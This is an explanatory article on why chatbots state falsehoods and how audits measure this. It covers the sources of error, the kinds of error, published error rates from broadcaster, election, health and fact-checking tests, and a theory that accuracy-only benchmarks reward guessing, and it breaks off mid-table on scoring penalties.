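# Why chatbots give wrong answers, and what it takes to check them

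## What counts as an error in a chatbot's answer, and where can it enter?

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot or Perplexity, is a program that replies to typed questions in ordinary prose. Each of these runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text. The continuation is nearly always fluent and sometimes false. A false answer may come from the training text, a web page the chatbot fetched, the wording of the question or a guess by the model. The finished sentence looks much the same in every case, so finding the source of an error requires knowing how the chatbot produces an answer.

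The question "Who is the Pope?" is enough to trace how an error can enter a chatbot's answer. Journalists at European public broadcasters put it to several chatbots in late May 2025, after Pope Francis had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave answers naming Francis. The answers appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded four chatbots' replies to questions about the news. The models behind those replies are now old, so the examples show kinds of error but don't measure how often today's chatbots make them.

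### From training text to published page

Errors can first enter during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no label in this text marks a statement as true or false. The text also includes plenty of mistakes and fiction, and it ends at a certain date. Text written between March 2013 and April 2025 names Francis as pope, so a model whose training text ends before his death cannot learn from it that he is no longer pope. Even accurate and current text would not prevent every error, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could use to predict them.

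In post-training, developers use human or automatic ratings of a model's replies to adjust how it answers. This stage also influences how readily the model abstains (declines to answer or replies "I don't know"), and the ratings can discourage abstaining. OpenAI's researchers argue that tests which count only correct answers favour a model that guesses over one that abstains. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of tests for made-up content, cites evidence that training a finished model on new facts can encourage it to make things up.

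Errors can next enter through the prompt, which is everything the model receives to respond to: the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation and hidden instructions from the company. The journalists' prompts, for instance, began with a request to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible. A question can also contain a false premise, or untrue assumption. For example, a model that answers "Why did Pope Francis resign?" without correcting the premise will give reasons for a resignation that never happened.

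Many chatbots next perform retrieval, which means they fetch documents, usually by web search, and give them to the model to answer from. This should have prevented the wrong answer about the Pope, since news pages from late May reported on Leo. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a companion to the broadcasters' study, notes that a source cited in ChatGPT's answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle did contain the correct information. In another case, the search itself went wrong. Copilot, answering a question about bird flu, said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC page from 2006.

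The model now generates the answer word by word (strictly, in units that may be shorter than a word). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given the prompt and the answer so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A model may write out a check of its own work, but the loop itself has no step that compares a finished sentence with the facts or with the retrieved page. In its answer about the Pope, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death.

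A chatbot's answer doesn't show the probabilities behind its words. A name that the model picked by a narrow margin looks the same as one that was nearly certain, and headings and links make both look researched. Perplexity put 19 links under an answer about the earthquake in Myanmar but referred to only three of them. Yle's journalists used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but do not support the text.

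Last, somebody may copy the answer into an article, a report or a web page. Readers may have no hint that a chatbot wrote it, and a chatbot can later find the page in a web search, or a later model can be trained on it. This already happens on a small scale. Gemini supported a sentence about Greenland with a link to another Gemini conversation that a user had shared online.

### Four kinds of error

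The same false sentence can call for quite different repairs, depending on how it relates to a source.

A made-up fact has no source. OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. In the broadcasters' study, ChatGPT produced a link to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor any EU policy of that name exists. Declining to answer would prevent such errors if the model could be relied on to do so at the right times.

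A chatbot can also give a wrong answer by accurately repeating a false claim from a source. Copilot's reply to Radio-Canada stated as fact that the United States was charging its trading partners tariffs equivalent to their own. This was the White House's account of its policy, and the broadcaster's evaluator noted that several economists had refuted it. Comparing the answer with the White House's account would not reveal the error, so a checker needs a second, independent source.

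Conversely, an answer can misreport an accurate source. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited presented the tariffs as punishment for the two countries' failure to act against fentanyl trafficking, so reading that page is enough to find the error.

The fourth kind of error is a statement that used to be true, or one that is true but answers a different question. Copilot's answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC gave NATO's membership as 30 and accurately cited a 2023 CBC story, but the correct number was 32 after Sweden joined in 2024. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini's answer was that no astronauts were currently stranded. The question was about two astronauts who had spent nine months on the International Space Station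 after their spacecraft malfunctioned. A checker who considers only whether a sentence is true, and not its date or the question, will miss errors like these.

An error can be of more than one kind. The answer Yle received about the Pope fits the pattern of errors caused by outdated training text, and it also misreported a page that contained the right name.

### Why bias needs a different test

Bias is a slant in what an answer selects or in its tone. It differs from inaccuracy because an answer can be biased even when every sentence in it is true, while an error such as a miscount of NATO's members favours nobody. Copilot's answer to a question from Czech Radio drew on an article about a debate between two opposing views but gave only one of them. Gemini's answer to a question about the length of Vladimir Putin's presidency relied entirely on Russian government sources: the Kremlin for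 two of them and Russia's embassy in Ireland for the third. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF's evaluator objected that these sources left out the two constitutional changes that had made such a long presidency possible.

To test accuracy, a checker splits the answer into claims that can be checked separately and compares each with evidence. This works poorly for detecting slant, because a slanted answer often misleads by leaving something out. ChatGPT's answer to a question about climate change stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers come from the cited source, but the answer omitted that only 29 of the events had enough data for a finding. Climate change had intensified 86 percent of those 29, while 25 of 219 is only 11 percent. To catch this, the checker has to compare the whole answer with the whole source and ask what a reader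 would wrongly conclude.

The broadcasters' study therefore asked its journalists separately how accurate the response was, whether it kept opinion apart from fact, whether it attributed opinions to a broadcaster that had not expressed them, and whether it gave a non-expert reader enough context and relevant perspectives. The last question requires judgement, because two careful people may disagree about which perspectives are relevant in a way they would not about which countries belong to NATO. Giving every side equal space does not solve this, because it can create false balance, which Yezza and colleagues list among the failures.

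### Wrong by what standard?

A statement can be wrong when compared with the world or with a particular source, and the two comparisons can give different results. A source may support a claim, contradict it or not address it, but none of these outcomes settles whether the claim is true.

| | True when the chatbot answered | False when the chatbot answered |
|---|---|---|
| **The cited source supports it** | A sound claim with a sound citation | NATO has 30 members, with a link to a news story from 2023 |
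| **The cited source does not support it** | Francis was the first Jesuit pope, with a link to Wikipedia's page about the broadcaster Yle | The tariffs fell on fentanyl-related goods, with a link to a White House page that explains them differently |

The true claim with the useless link comes from the same ChatGPT answer that named Francis as the current pope. The claim doesn't mislead readers about Francis, but anyone who follows the link to confirm it will find nothing there.

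The choice of standard changes how chatbots compare. In the broadcasters' study, each of the four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of its responses. Gemini, however, had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its responses, compared with 15 to 24 percent for the others. That difference matters more to someone who has to document a fact than to someone who only wants a quick answer.

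Bang and colleagues also judge answers against the model's own training text. They imagine a model whose training text ends in September 2023 and a user who asks it, late in 2024, about the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers with the Tokyo Games of 2021. This is false, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training text. In another example, the user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they were held. Bang and colleagues count the answer "Paris" as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place there.

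The distinction is useful to developers because fixing the Tokyo answer requires newer information, while fixing the Paris answer requires closer attention to the input. Outsiders find it harder to apply because they can rarely inspect a model's training text. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. For someone who wants to know about the latest Games, Tokyo is the wrong answer regardless of what the training text contained.

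Researchers also commonly divide errors into failures of faithfulness, where the answer departs from its input, and failures of factuality, where it departs from the facts. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that this division conflates where an error came from with how it is judged. The objection is fair, since we can be certain from the calendar that the answer about the Pope was false, but can only infer why the model produced it.

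### The word "hallucination"

People usually call a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", but researchers disagree about what the word means and whether to use it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five leading conferences. Only 35 percent of the papers defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought research should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported doing so in their own work.

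One complaint is that "hallucination" misdescribes the machine. A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, but an essay from the United Nations University objects that a language model perceives nothing at all. The word also suggests a malfunction. An essay in the magazine Undark (2023) preferred "bullshitting", arguing that designers had built these systems to impress or persuade without taking care over truth, so a false answer is the product working as designed. Bender and Inie (2026) go further in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, arguing that human-like words present the program as an agent and hide the people who are accountable for it. They also object to "make up" and "mistakes", which rules out most plain English substitutes.

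Some writers now use "confabulation" instead of "hallucination". Clinicians use the term for false memories that a patient produces to fill a gap, with no intention to deceive. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that persist however the question is reworded, because the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't reach it. If a rewording that adds no hint brings out the right answer, the model had the knowledge, and they call the error a "semantic illusion". They keep "hallucination" as the name for both. *Why “Hallucination”?*, an essay by Pearson (2024), uses "undesirable output" in its subtitle, and Bender and Inie later took up the phrase. It avoids the comparison with a mind but is very broad, since a rude reply or a reply in the wrong language is undesirable too.

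No alternative has replaced the word "hallucination", which is used here only for a plausible false statement that the model makes up rather than repeats from a source. Of the four kinds of error, only the made-up fact is a hallucination. The answer "Paris" in the Mars example is not one, because it is true. The definition can be hard to apply because it depends on where a statement came from, which a reader who has only the answer often cannot tell. For example, ChatGPT's reply to the Swiss broadcaster SRF about China's exports contained precise figures that appeared in neither of the two sources it cited. SRF's journalist found it nearly impossible to establish whether the figures were true or hallucinated.

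## How often are chatbots wrong, and why do the published rates differ?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the share of faulty chatbot answers ranged from a few percent to more than 80 percent. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests, though the chatbots also differ. Some researchers asked everyday questions, while others wrote questions to bring out mistakes. Some marked an answer as faulty if it had a bad link, while others did so only if it repeated a known falsehood.

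### Everyday questions

The study by the EBU and the BBC tested chatbots in conditions fairly close to ordinary use. Its organisers chose 30 questions from audiences' search queries, without regard to difficulty. The broadcasters put them to the free versions of four chatbots in May and June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. For accuracy, "significant" meant the mistake could materially mislead a reader. Significant sourcing problems affected 31 percent of answers, inaccuracy 20 percent and missing context 14 percent, and some answers had more than one of these problems.

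Gemini raised the overall figure, mainly because of its poor sourcing. It had a significant problem in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three chatbots. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 percent. The 20 percent figure is a better measure than the 45 percent of how often these chatbots got the news itself wrong.

The topic also mattered. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A study that asked only about settled facts would have reported a far lower rate for the same chatbots.

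Voting questions are also everyday questions, but their answers vary by place and change with the law. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, tested the default free models of six developers (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For each of ten American states, the researchers wrote 15 questions that a voter might ask and five leading questions based on disputed or false claims. They asked each model every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Before grading the answers to the voters' questions, they compiled a full answer to each question from official sources.

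In English, 71 percent of the answers to the voters' questions were accurate and complete. Another 16 percent were essentially correct but incomplete or unclear, 6 percent were outdated, and 6 percent were otherwise inaccurate. The ISD team reports a headline rate of 29 percent for all faulty answers and a rate of 12 percent for answers that could seriously mislead a voter, which excludes the incomplete ones. The 12 percent rate seems generous, because the team's own grading guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

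Many of the errors involved rules that had recently changed. Every model gave an outdated answer in at least one language when asked about mistakes on Pennsylvania's mail ballots. The answers did not reflect a 2025 court ruling that a wrong or missing date on the envelope cannot by itself disqualify a ballot. The researchers chose their ten states partly because of such changes, so the error rates probably overstate the national average.

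A second election test, by the British think tank Demos, found a much higher error rate. Chatbots made factual errors in 34.1 percent of their answers, including a wrong election date and an invented candidate, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*. Demos asked about British elections, but the chatbots it tested included Replika, which is designed for companionship, so the higher rate doesn't show that chatbots are less accurate about British elections than American ones.

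### Questions built around falsehoods

Other researchers start from a false claim or a common myth and test whether the chatbot accepts it. Their rates measure how chatbots respond to misinformation, which is a small part of what people ask about.

For a medical audit in the journal BMJ Open, researchers asked five chatbots 50 health questions each in February 2025, on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They wrote the questions to "strain" the models towards misinformation or bad advice. BMJ Group's April 2026 press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, reports that half of the 250 answers were problematic and 20 percent highly so. An answer counted as problematic if someone who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment. Open-ended questions,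 which typically called for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common such answers are.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run a similar test on current affairs since 2024. In each round, its analysts choose ten false claims spreading online at the time. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes three ways they ask chatbots about each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request posed as someone who wants to produce misinformation. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims in 35 percent of their answers in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

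The American public broadcaster NPR got a more encouraging result when it worked with NewsGuard in July 2026. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, testers asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots corrected the false premise. On average, they debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time.

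These results don't establish that chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, because the tests differed. NPR left out malicious requests, which make up a third of NewsGuard's prompts. Some of NPR's narratives were also seven months old, so fact-checkers had had time to publish corrections, whereas NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had already recorded 75 percent of answers as debunks, as high a share as NPR found, a year before NPR's test and with malicious requests included.

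NewsGuard's own "doubling" should also be read with care. The share of answers repeating a false claim was 28 percent in June 2025, as NewsGuard reported at the time, then 20 percent in July and 35 percent in August. In January 2026 it was a little over 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Chatbots are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much within three months. Each round uses ten new claims, and some claims are harder to debunk than others. The jump from July to August 2025 was nearly as large as the rise over the whole year, so comparing one August with the next gives only weak evidence of a trend.

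The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots even earlier, just before it published its own article on a claim. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutrally worded question about the claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. In five months they found 39 major errors. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model mistook a fake picture of a broken aircraft window for a real one.

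The number 39 doesn't give an error rate because Full Fact didn't publish how many questions it asked. It also isn't a count of wrong answers, because several items on the list cover more than one model. The item about an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission covers four. When the reporters repeated their questions after publication, all the models that had been wrong about the aircraft window answered correctly, but six of the 39 errors date from after publication, when a correction was already online.

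### What counts as a failure

A study's published rate can depend more on how serious a problem must be to count than on any difference between chatbots. In the broadcasters' study, 45 percent of the answers had a significant problem, and 81 percent had a problem of some kind.

Published rates also depend on whether a refusal counts as a failure. The chatbots that NewsGuard tested gave no answer to 31 percent of prompts in August 2024 and to none a year later. The rate of false claims nearly doubled over that year, but the broader rate that NewsGuard (2025) also published, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49 to 35 percent. Because the chatbots now answered questions that they used to decline, they made more false claims and also gave more correct debunks, up from 51 to 65 percent of prompts. A refusal does less harm than a confident falsehood to a reader who would otherwise look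 elsewhere, so a combined rate hides an important difference.

Error rates also depend on how much an answer must get right. The models in the ISD test refuted the false or misleading claim in 91 percent of the English leading questions, but only 71 percent of their answers to ordinary voters' questions were accurate and complete. A model can refute a rumour by getting one central point right, whereas telling someone how to vote requires including every relevant deadline, document and exception. When asked directly about the four identifying digits on Utah's mail ballots, the models explained in 10 of 12 answers that a signature check can stand in for missing digits. They explained this in only 4 of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail.

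Grading also adds some error. De la Fuente and colleagues had a language model grade the answers to the leading questions. Analysts rechecked 5 percent of those answers and judged the grading between 92 and 100 percent accurate, so the true share of refutations could be several points away from 91 percent.

Published rates also differ because most audits grade whole answers, while some researchers grade each claim. A study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, found that about one claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources, NPR reported. That rate can't be compared directly with a finding that 45 percent of answers had a significant problem, because one answer can contain many claims. If each claim independently had a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, the chance of at least one unsupported claim in an answer with *n* claims would be 1 − (8/9)^*n*, or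 about 45 percent for five claims and 69 percent for ten. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which lowers these percentages, and an unsupported claim may still be true. Even so, longer answers will usually look worse when researchers grade them whole.

### The companies' objections

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had not tested what ordinary people use. Full Fact sent its questions through an application programming interface (API), the connection that developers use to build a model into their own software. The objection is fair because a company's app can add hidden instructions, filters and other safeguards that the API lacks. The ISD team list the same limitation for five of their six models. The apps aren't necessarily reliable, though, since the broadcasters and NPR used the consumer products and still found many errors.

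OpenAI also objected that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This objection is stronger, because most of the listed errors concern pictures and videos, and a model that cannot open a post has to rely on the surrounding text. Such a model could still reply that it cannot see the picture. ChatGPT instead matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to footage from Tel Aviv, and gave a date, a news outlet and a street name. A user who pastes a link into a chatbot could get the same kind of answer.

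Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models. Two of the three were from the older 2.5 series, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was from what Full Fact describes as Google's most recent generation. It appears in nine of the 39 items. Google also retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that the answers "consistently debunked" them. But by then Full Fact's articles were online, and its reporters had already seen models give corrected answers that cited those articles, so Google's retest can't show how its website would have answered while the rumours were fresh.

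Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The questions were unusual, so NPR's result doesn't measure the share of all chatbot answers that are wrong. The objection about context has some merit against the three-quarters figure. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion, and NPR treated partial successes as failures. In one such partial success, Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as the reporting of a French magazine, and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A careful reader would benefit from that caution, but a hurried one would probably believe the story.

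The same complaint hardly applies to NPR's comparison with search engines, which counted only answers that did not challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed this way less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. The rule for search engines was also lenient. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, whether or not anyone would have clicked on it.

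AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine. A chatbot can evidently make a fair number of errors and still leave its users better informed.

### Which rates can be compared

The main audits measured different things, so their rates do not form a ranking or a trend.

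| Test | Date of answers | Questions | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | Common questions about the news | Answers with any significant problem | 45% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voters' questions in ten American states, in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate answers | 29% |
| BMJ Group | February 2025 | Health questions meant to strain the chatbot | Answers that could lead to harm or ineffective treatment | 50% |
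| NewsGuard | August 2025 | Ten current false claims, each put in three ways | Answers that repeat the false claim | 35% |
| NPR | July 2026 | 15 state-spread falsehoods, each put in two ways | Answers that do not fully debunk the falsehood | About 25% |
| Full Fact | From February 2026 | Claims awaiting a fact-check | Major errors, without a total of questions | None |

Comparisons within one test are safer than comparisons between tests. The ISD team asked the same models the same questions in English and Spanish, and 71 percent of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of the Spanish ones. Every model did worse in Spanish, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. In English, GPT-5.5 scored 89 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while the other four models scored between 61 and 66 percent. The top two differ by about eight answers out of 150, which could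 easily be chance, but their lead over the other four is too large to be chance. Meta's result is less comparable because the researchers had to collect its answers by hand.

They also asked each question only once, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a follow-up test in which the charity asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The models answered many of the questions reliably, but in a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, which a single round of questions would have missed.

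The BBC's own figures allow a rough comparison over time. Its journalists found significant problems in 51 percent of answers from December 2024 and 37 percent of those from mid-2025. The improvement is more impressive because the second round used only free versions, while the first included some paid ones. But the organisers had to fix the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle less well. The chatbots probably improved, though perhaps by less than 14 percentage points.

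Rankings of chatbots don't carry over from one task to another. In NewsGuard's test of August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10 percent of its answers and ChatGPT in 40 percent, according to The Decoder. In a test on voters' questions ten months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did far better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had changed between the two tests, and so had the task, from avoiding false claims to giving complete instructions.

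The age of a model matters most in the medical audit. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the versions tested, including ChatGPT 3.5, from November 2022. Newer models did better in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a small study of questions about a wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four each from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. This is weak evidence of progress since the medical audit, because the study had only 11 answers per chatbot and its questions were not meant to provoke mistakes. References remained a weak point in newer models. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, between 18 and 50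 percent of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated.

None of these audits gives an error rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. These models may well make fewer mistakes, but the older results cannot show how many fewer. Even a rate for the strongest model would not describe everyone's experience, since many people use whatever a company offers for free. The ISD team tested free default models for that reason, and even among those, the share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 61 to 89 percent.

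Abstention rates for the newest models are missing too, and the 2025 rates varied between tests. The broadcasters counted 17 refusals in 3,113 questions, and the medical researchers counted two in 250, so chatbots in those two tests nearly always responded even when they did not know the answer. The share of NewsGuard's prompts that got no real answer fell from 11.5 percent in June 2025 to 5 percent in July and zero in August.

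## Why would a model state falsehoods even if its training text were all true?

A language model would still make up facts even if its training text contained no false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of why in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a Nature article that revises OpenAI's preprint of September 2025. They argue that pretraining leaves a model guessing at facts that follow no pattern, and that post-training does not stop the guessing because the most popular tests reward it.

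A program could avoid stating falsehoods by replying "I don't know" to everything, or by reciting only sentences from an error-free training text. Pretraining isn't meant to produce either kind of program, because it fits a model to the whole range of text in the source, including text missing from the training sample. The proof has to show why a model fitted this way makes errors, and which errors to expect.

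### From judging text to writing it

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier task of deciding whether a given text is valid. They assume a finite collection of plausible texts, each either valid or an error, and training text that contains only valid ones. "I don't know" counts as valid. They imagine a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. The test-taker must label each item "valid" or "error".

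Any language model can serve as the test-taker, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are *E* possible errors, a text gets the label "valid" when the model's probability for it is above 1/*E*, and the label "error" otherwise. The theorem ties the share of wrong labels to the share of errors in what the model writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × mislabelling rate − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid texts and δ (delta) measures how well calibrated the model is. A model that mislabels 10 percent of the items will make errors in at least about 20 percent of its output, minus the two corrections.

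The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Suppose an error is labeled "valid" based on the model's probabilities. That error makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/*E*, so it appears in the output more than twice as often as in the test.

Now suppose that 5 percent of the test consists of valid texts labeled "error". Valid texts make up half the test, so these texts make up 10 percent of the source. The model gives each of them a very low probability. If its output still contains low-probability texts as often as the source does, errors must make up the difference.

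The correction *V*/*E* is small when a question has many more wrong answers than valid ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. For a true-or-false question, the correction is so large that this bound is useless, and a separate theorem covers multiple choice.

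The other correction, δ, is the gap between the share of the source text that lies above the 1/*E* line and the share of the model's own output that does. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a forecast of "30 percent". A small δ is a weaker requirement, since it concerns a single dividing line. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the gap were large, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the line together would improve the model's predictions, and training makes such improvements.

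The bound therefore may not force errors on a badly calibrated model, and post-training often changes calibration. OpenAI reprinted charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The theorem holds for any model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small, which in practice means for base models, which have had no post-training.

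### Spelling has a pattern and birthdays do not

The bound is useful because researchers already understand what makes labelling hard. A model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", and to judge the spelling of new sentences, because the same words and letter patterns recur throughout the training text. A person's name or job doesn't predict their birthday, so a model whose training text didn't include the date has no basis for telling it from the other 364. OpenAI compares this to sorting photographs of pets by their birthdays, which no amount of training on other pets would make possible.

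Even when there is a pattern to learn, a model can give wrong answers if it represents that pattern badly. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models receive text in chunks, in this case something like D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, needed no extra facts to reach the right answer, 1, because it used a better method and spelled the word letter by letter.

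### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how many birthdays a model must guess. This is the share of training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the training text. It builds on a statistical method of Alan Turing's. In a random sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new.

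Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, a singleton rate of 20 percent. By Turing's estimate, about 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A calibrated base model produces such statements about as often as the source does, but it has to guess the date and is right one time in 365. At least about 20 percent of its birthday statements are therefore wrong.

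The singleton rate, the share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text, matters because a text with many such birthdays is probably missing many more. The model may still get the one-off birthdays right, since it may well memorise a date from a single newspaper obituary.

The exact theorem subtracts three amounts from the singleton rate: δ, the half-point for the number of possible dates, and an allowance for luck in sampling. The allowance is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. With 100 million examples it is about 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would, with 99 percent probability, get at least 18 percent wrong. With one million examples the allowance is nearly 12 points and the minimum falls to about 8 percent. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also proves that the bound is nearly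 as high as it could be, using the example of a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training text and guesses the rest at random. That model's error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate.

The theory fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since most capitals appear many times in any large collection of text. It fits references to books and articles less well. Authors and publishers repeat these in many places, so the singleton rate should be low, yet models are known to fabricate them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. That is plausible, but it means a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy.

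Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough to control completely. They trained the models on 10,000 facts about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The singleton rate alone might suggest an increase twice as large, but calibration also worsened, and the bound is lower when calibration is worse.

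They also deliberately worsened calibration by repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40 percent without reducing accuracy. The results support the theory, but the setting was built to match it, and the journal's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who devised the theory.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when asked about an obscure birthday, and to some extent it does. But most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore never scores less than an abstention and scores more on average if it could be right, with even a random date averaging 1/365 of a point.

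On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly. It answered only 20.8 percent wrongly because it abstained on 63.2 percent. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, but if a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, with about −5 points per hundred questions against about −56 for o4-mini.

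Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user solve the problem should get a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations should get a 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a falsehood. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but they include several that companies regularly quote when they release a model.

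OpenAI argues that evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and models for release, and so end up favouring models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to a more direct route through reward models, the programs that rate answers during post-training, which can also penalise a model for declining to answer. Language models that act as graders tend to prefer longer answers, and often miss subtle errors in fluent ones.

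### Putting a price on wrong answers

An old remedy from school exams is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers. This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold, provided its confidence is accurate. The table works this out for an answer that is 80 percent likely to be right.

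| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80 percent confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Abstain |

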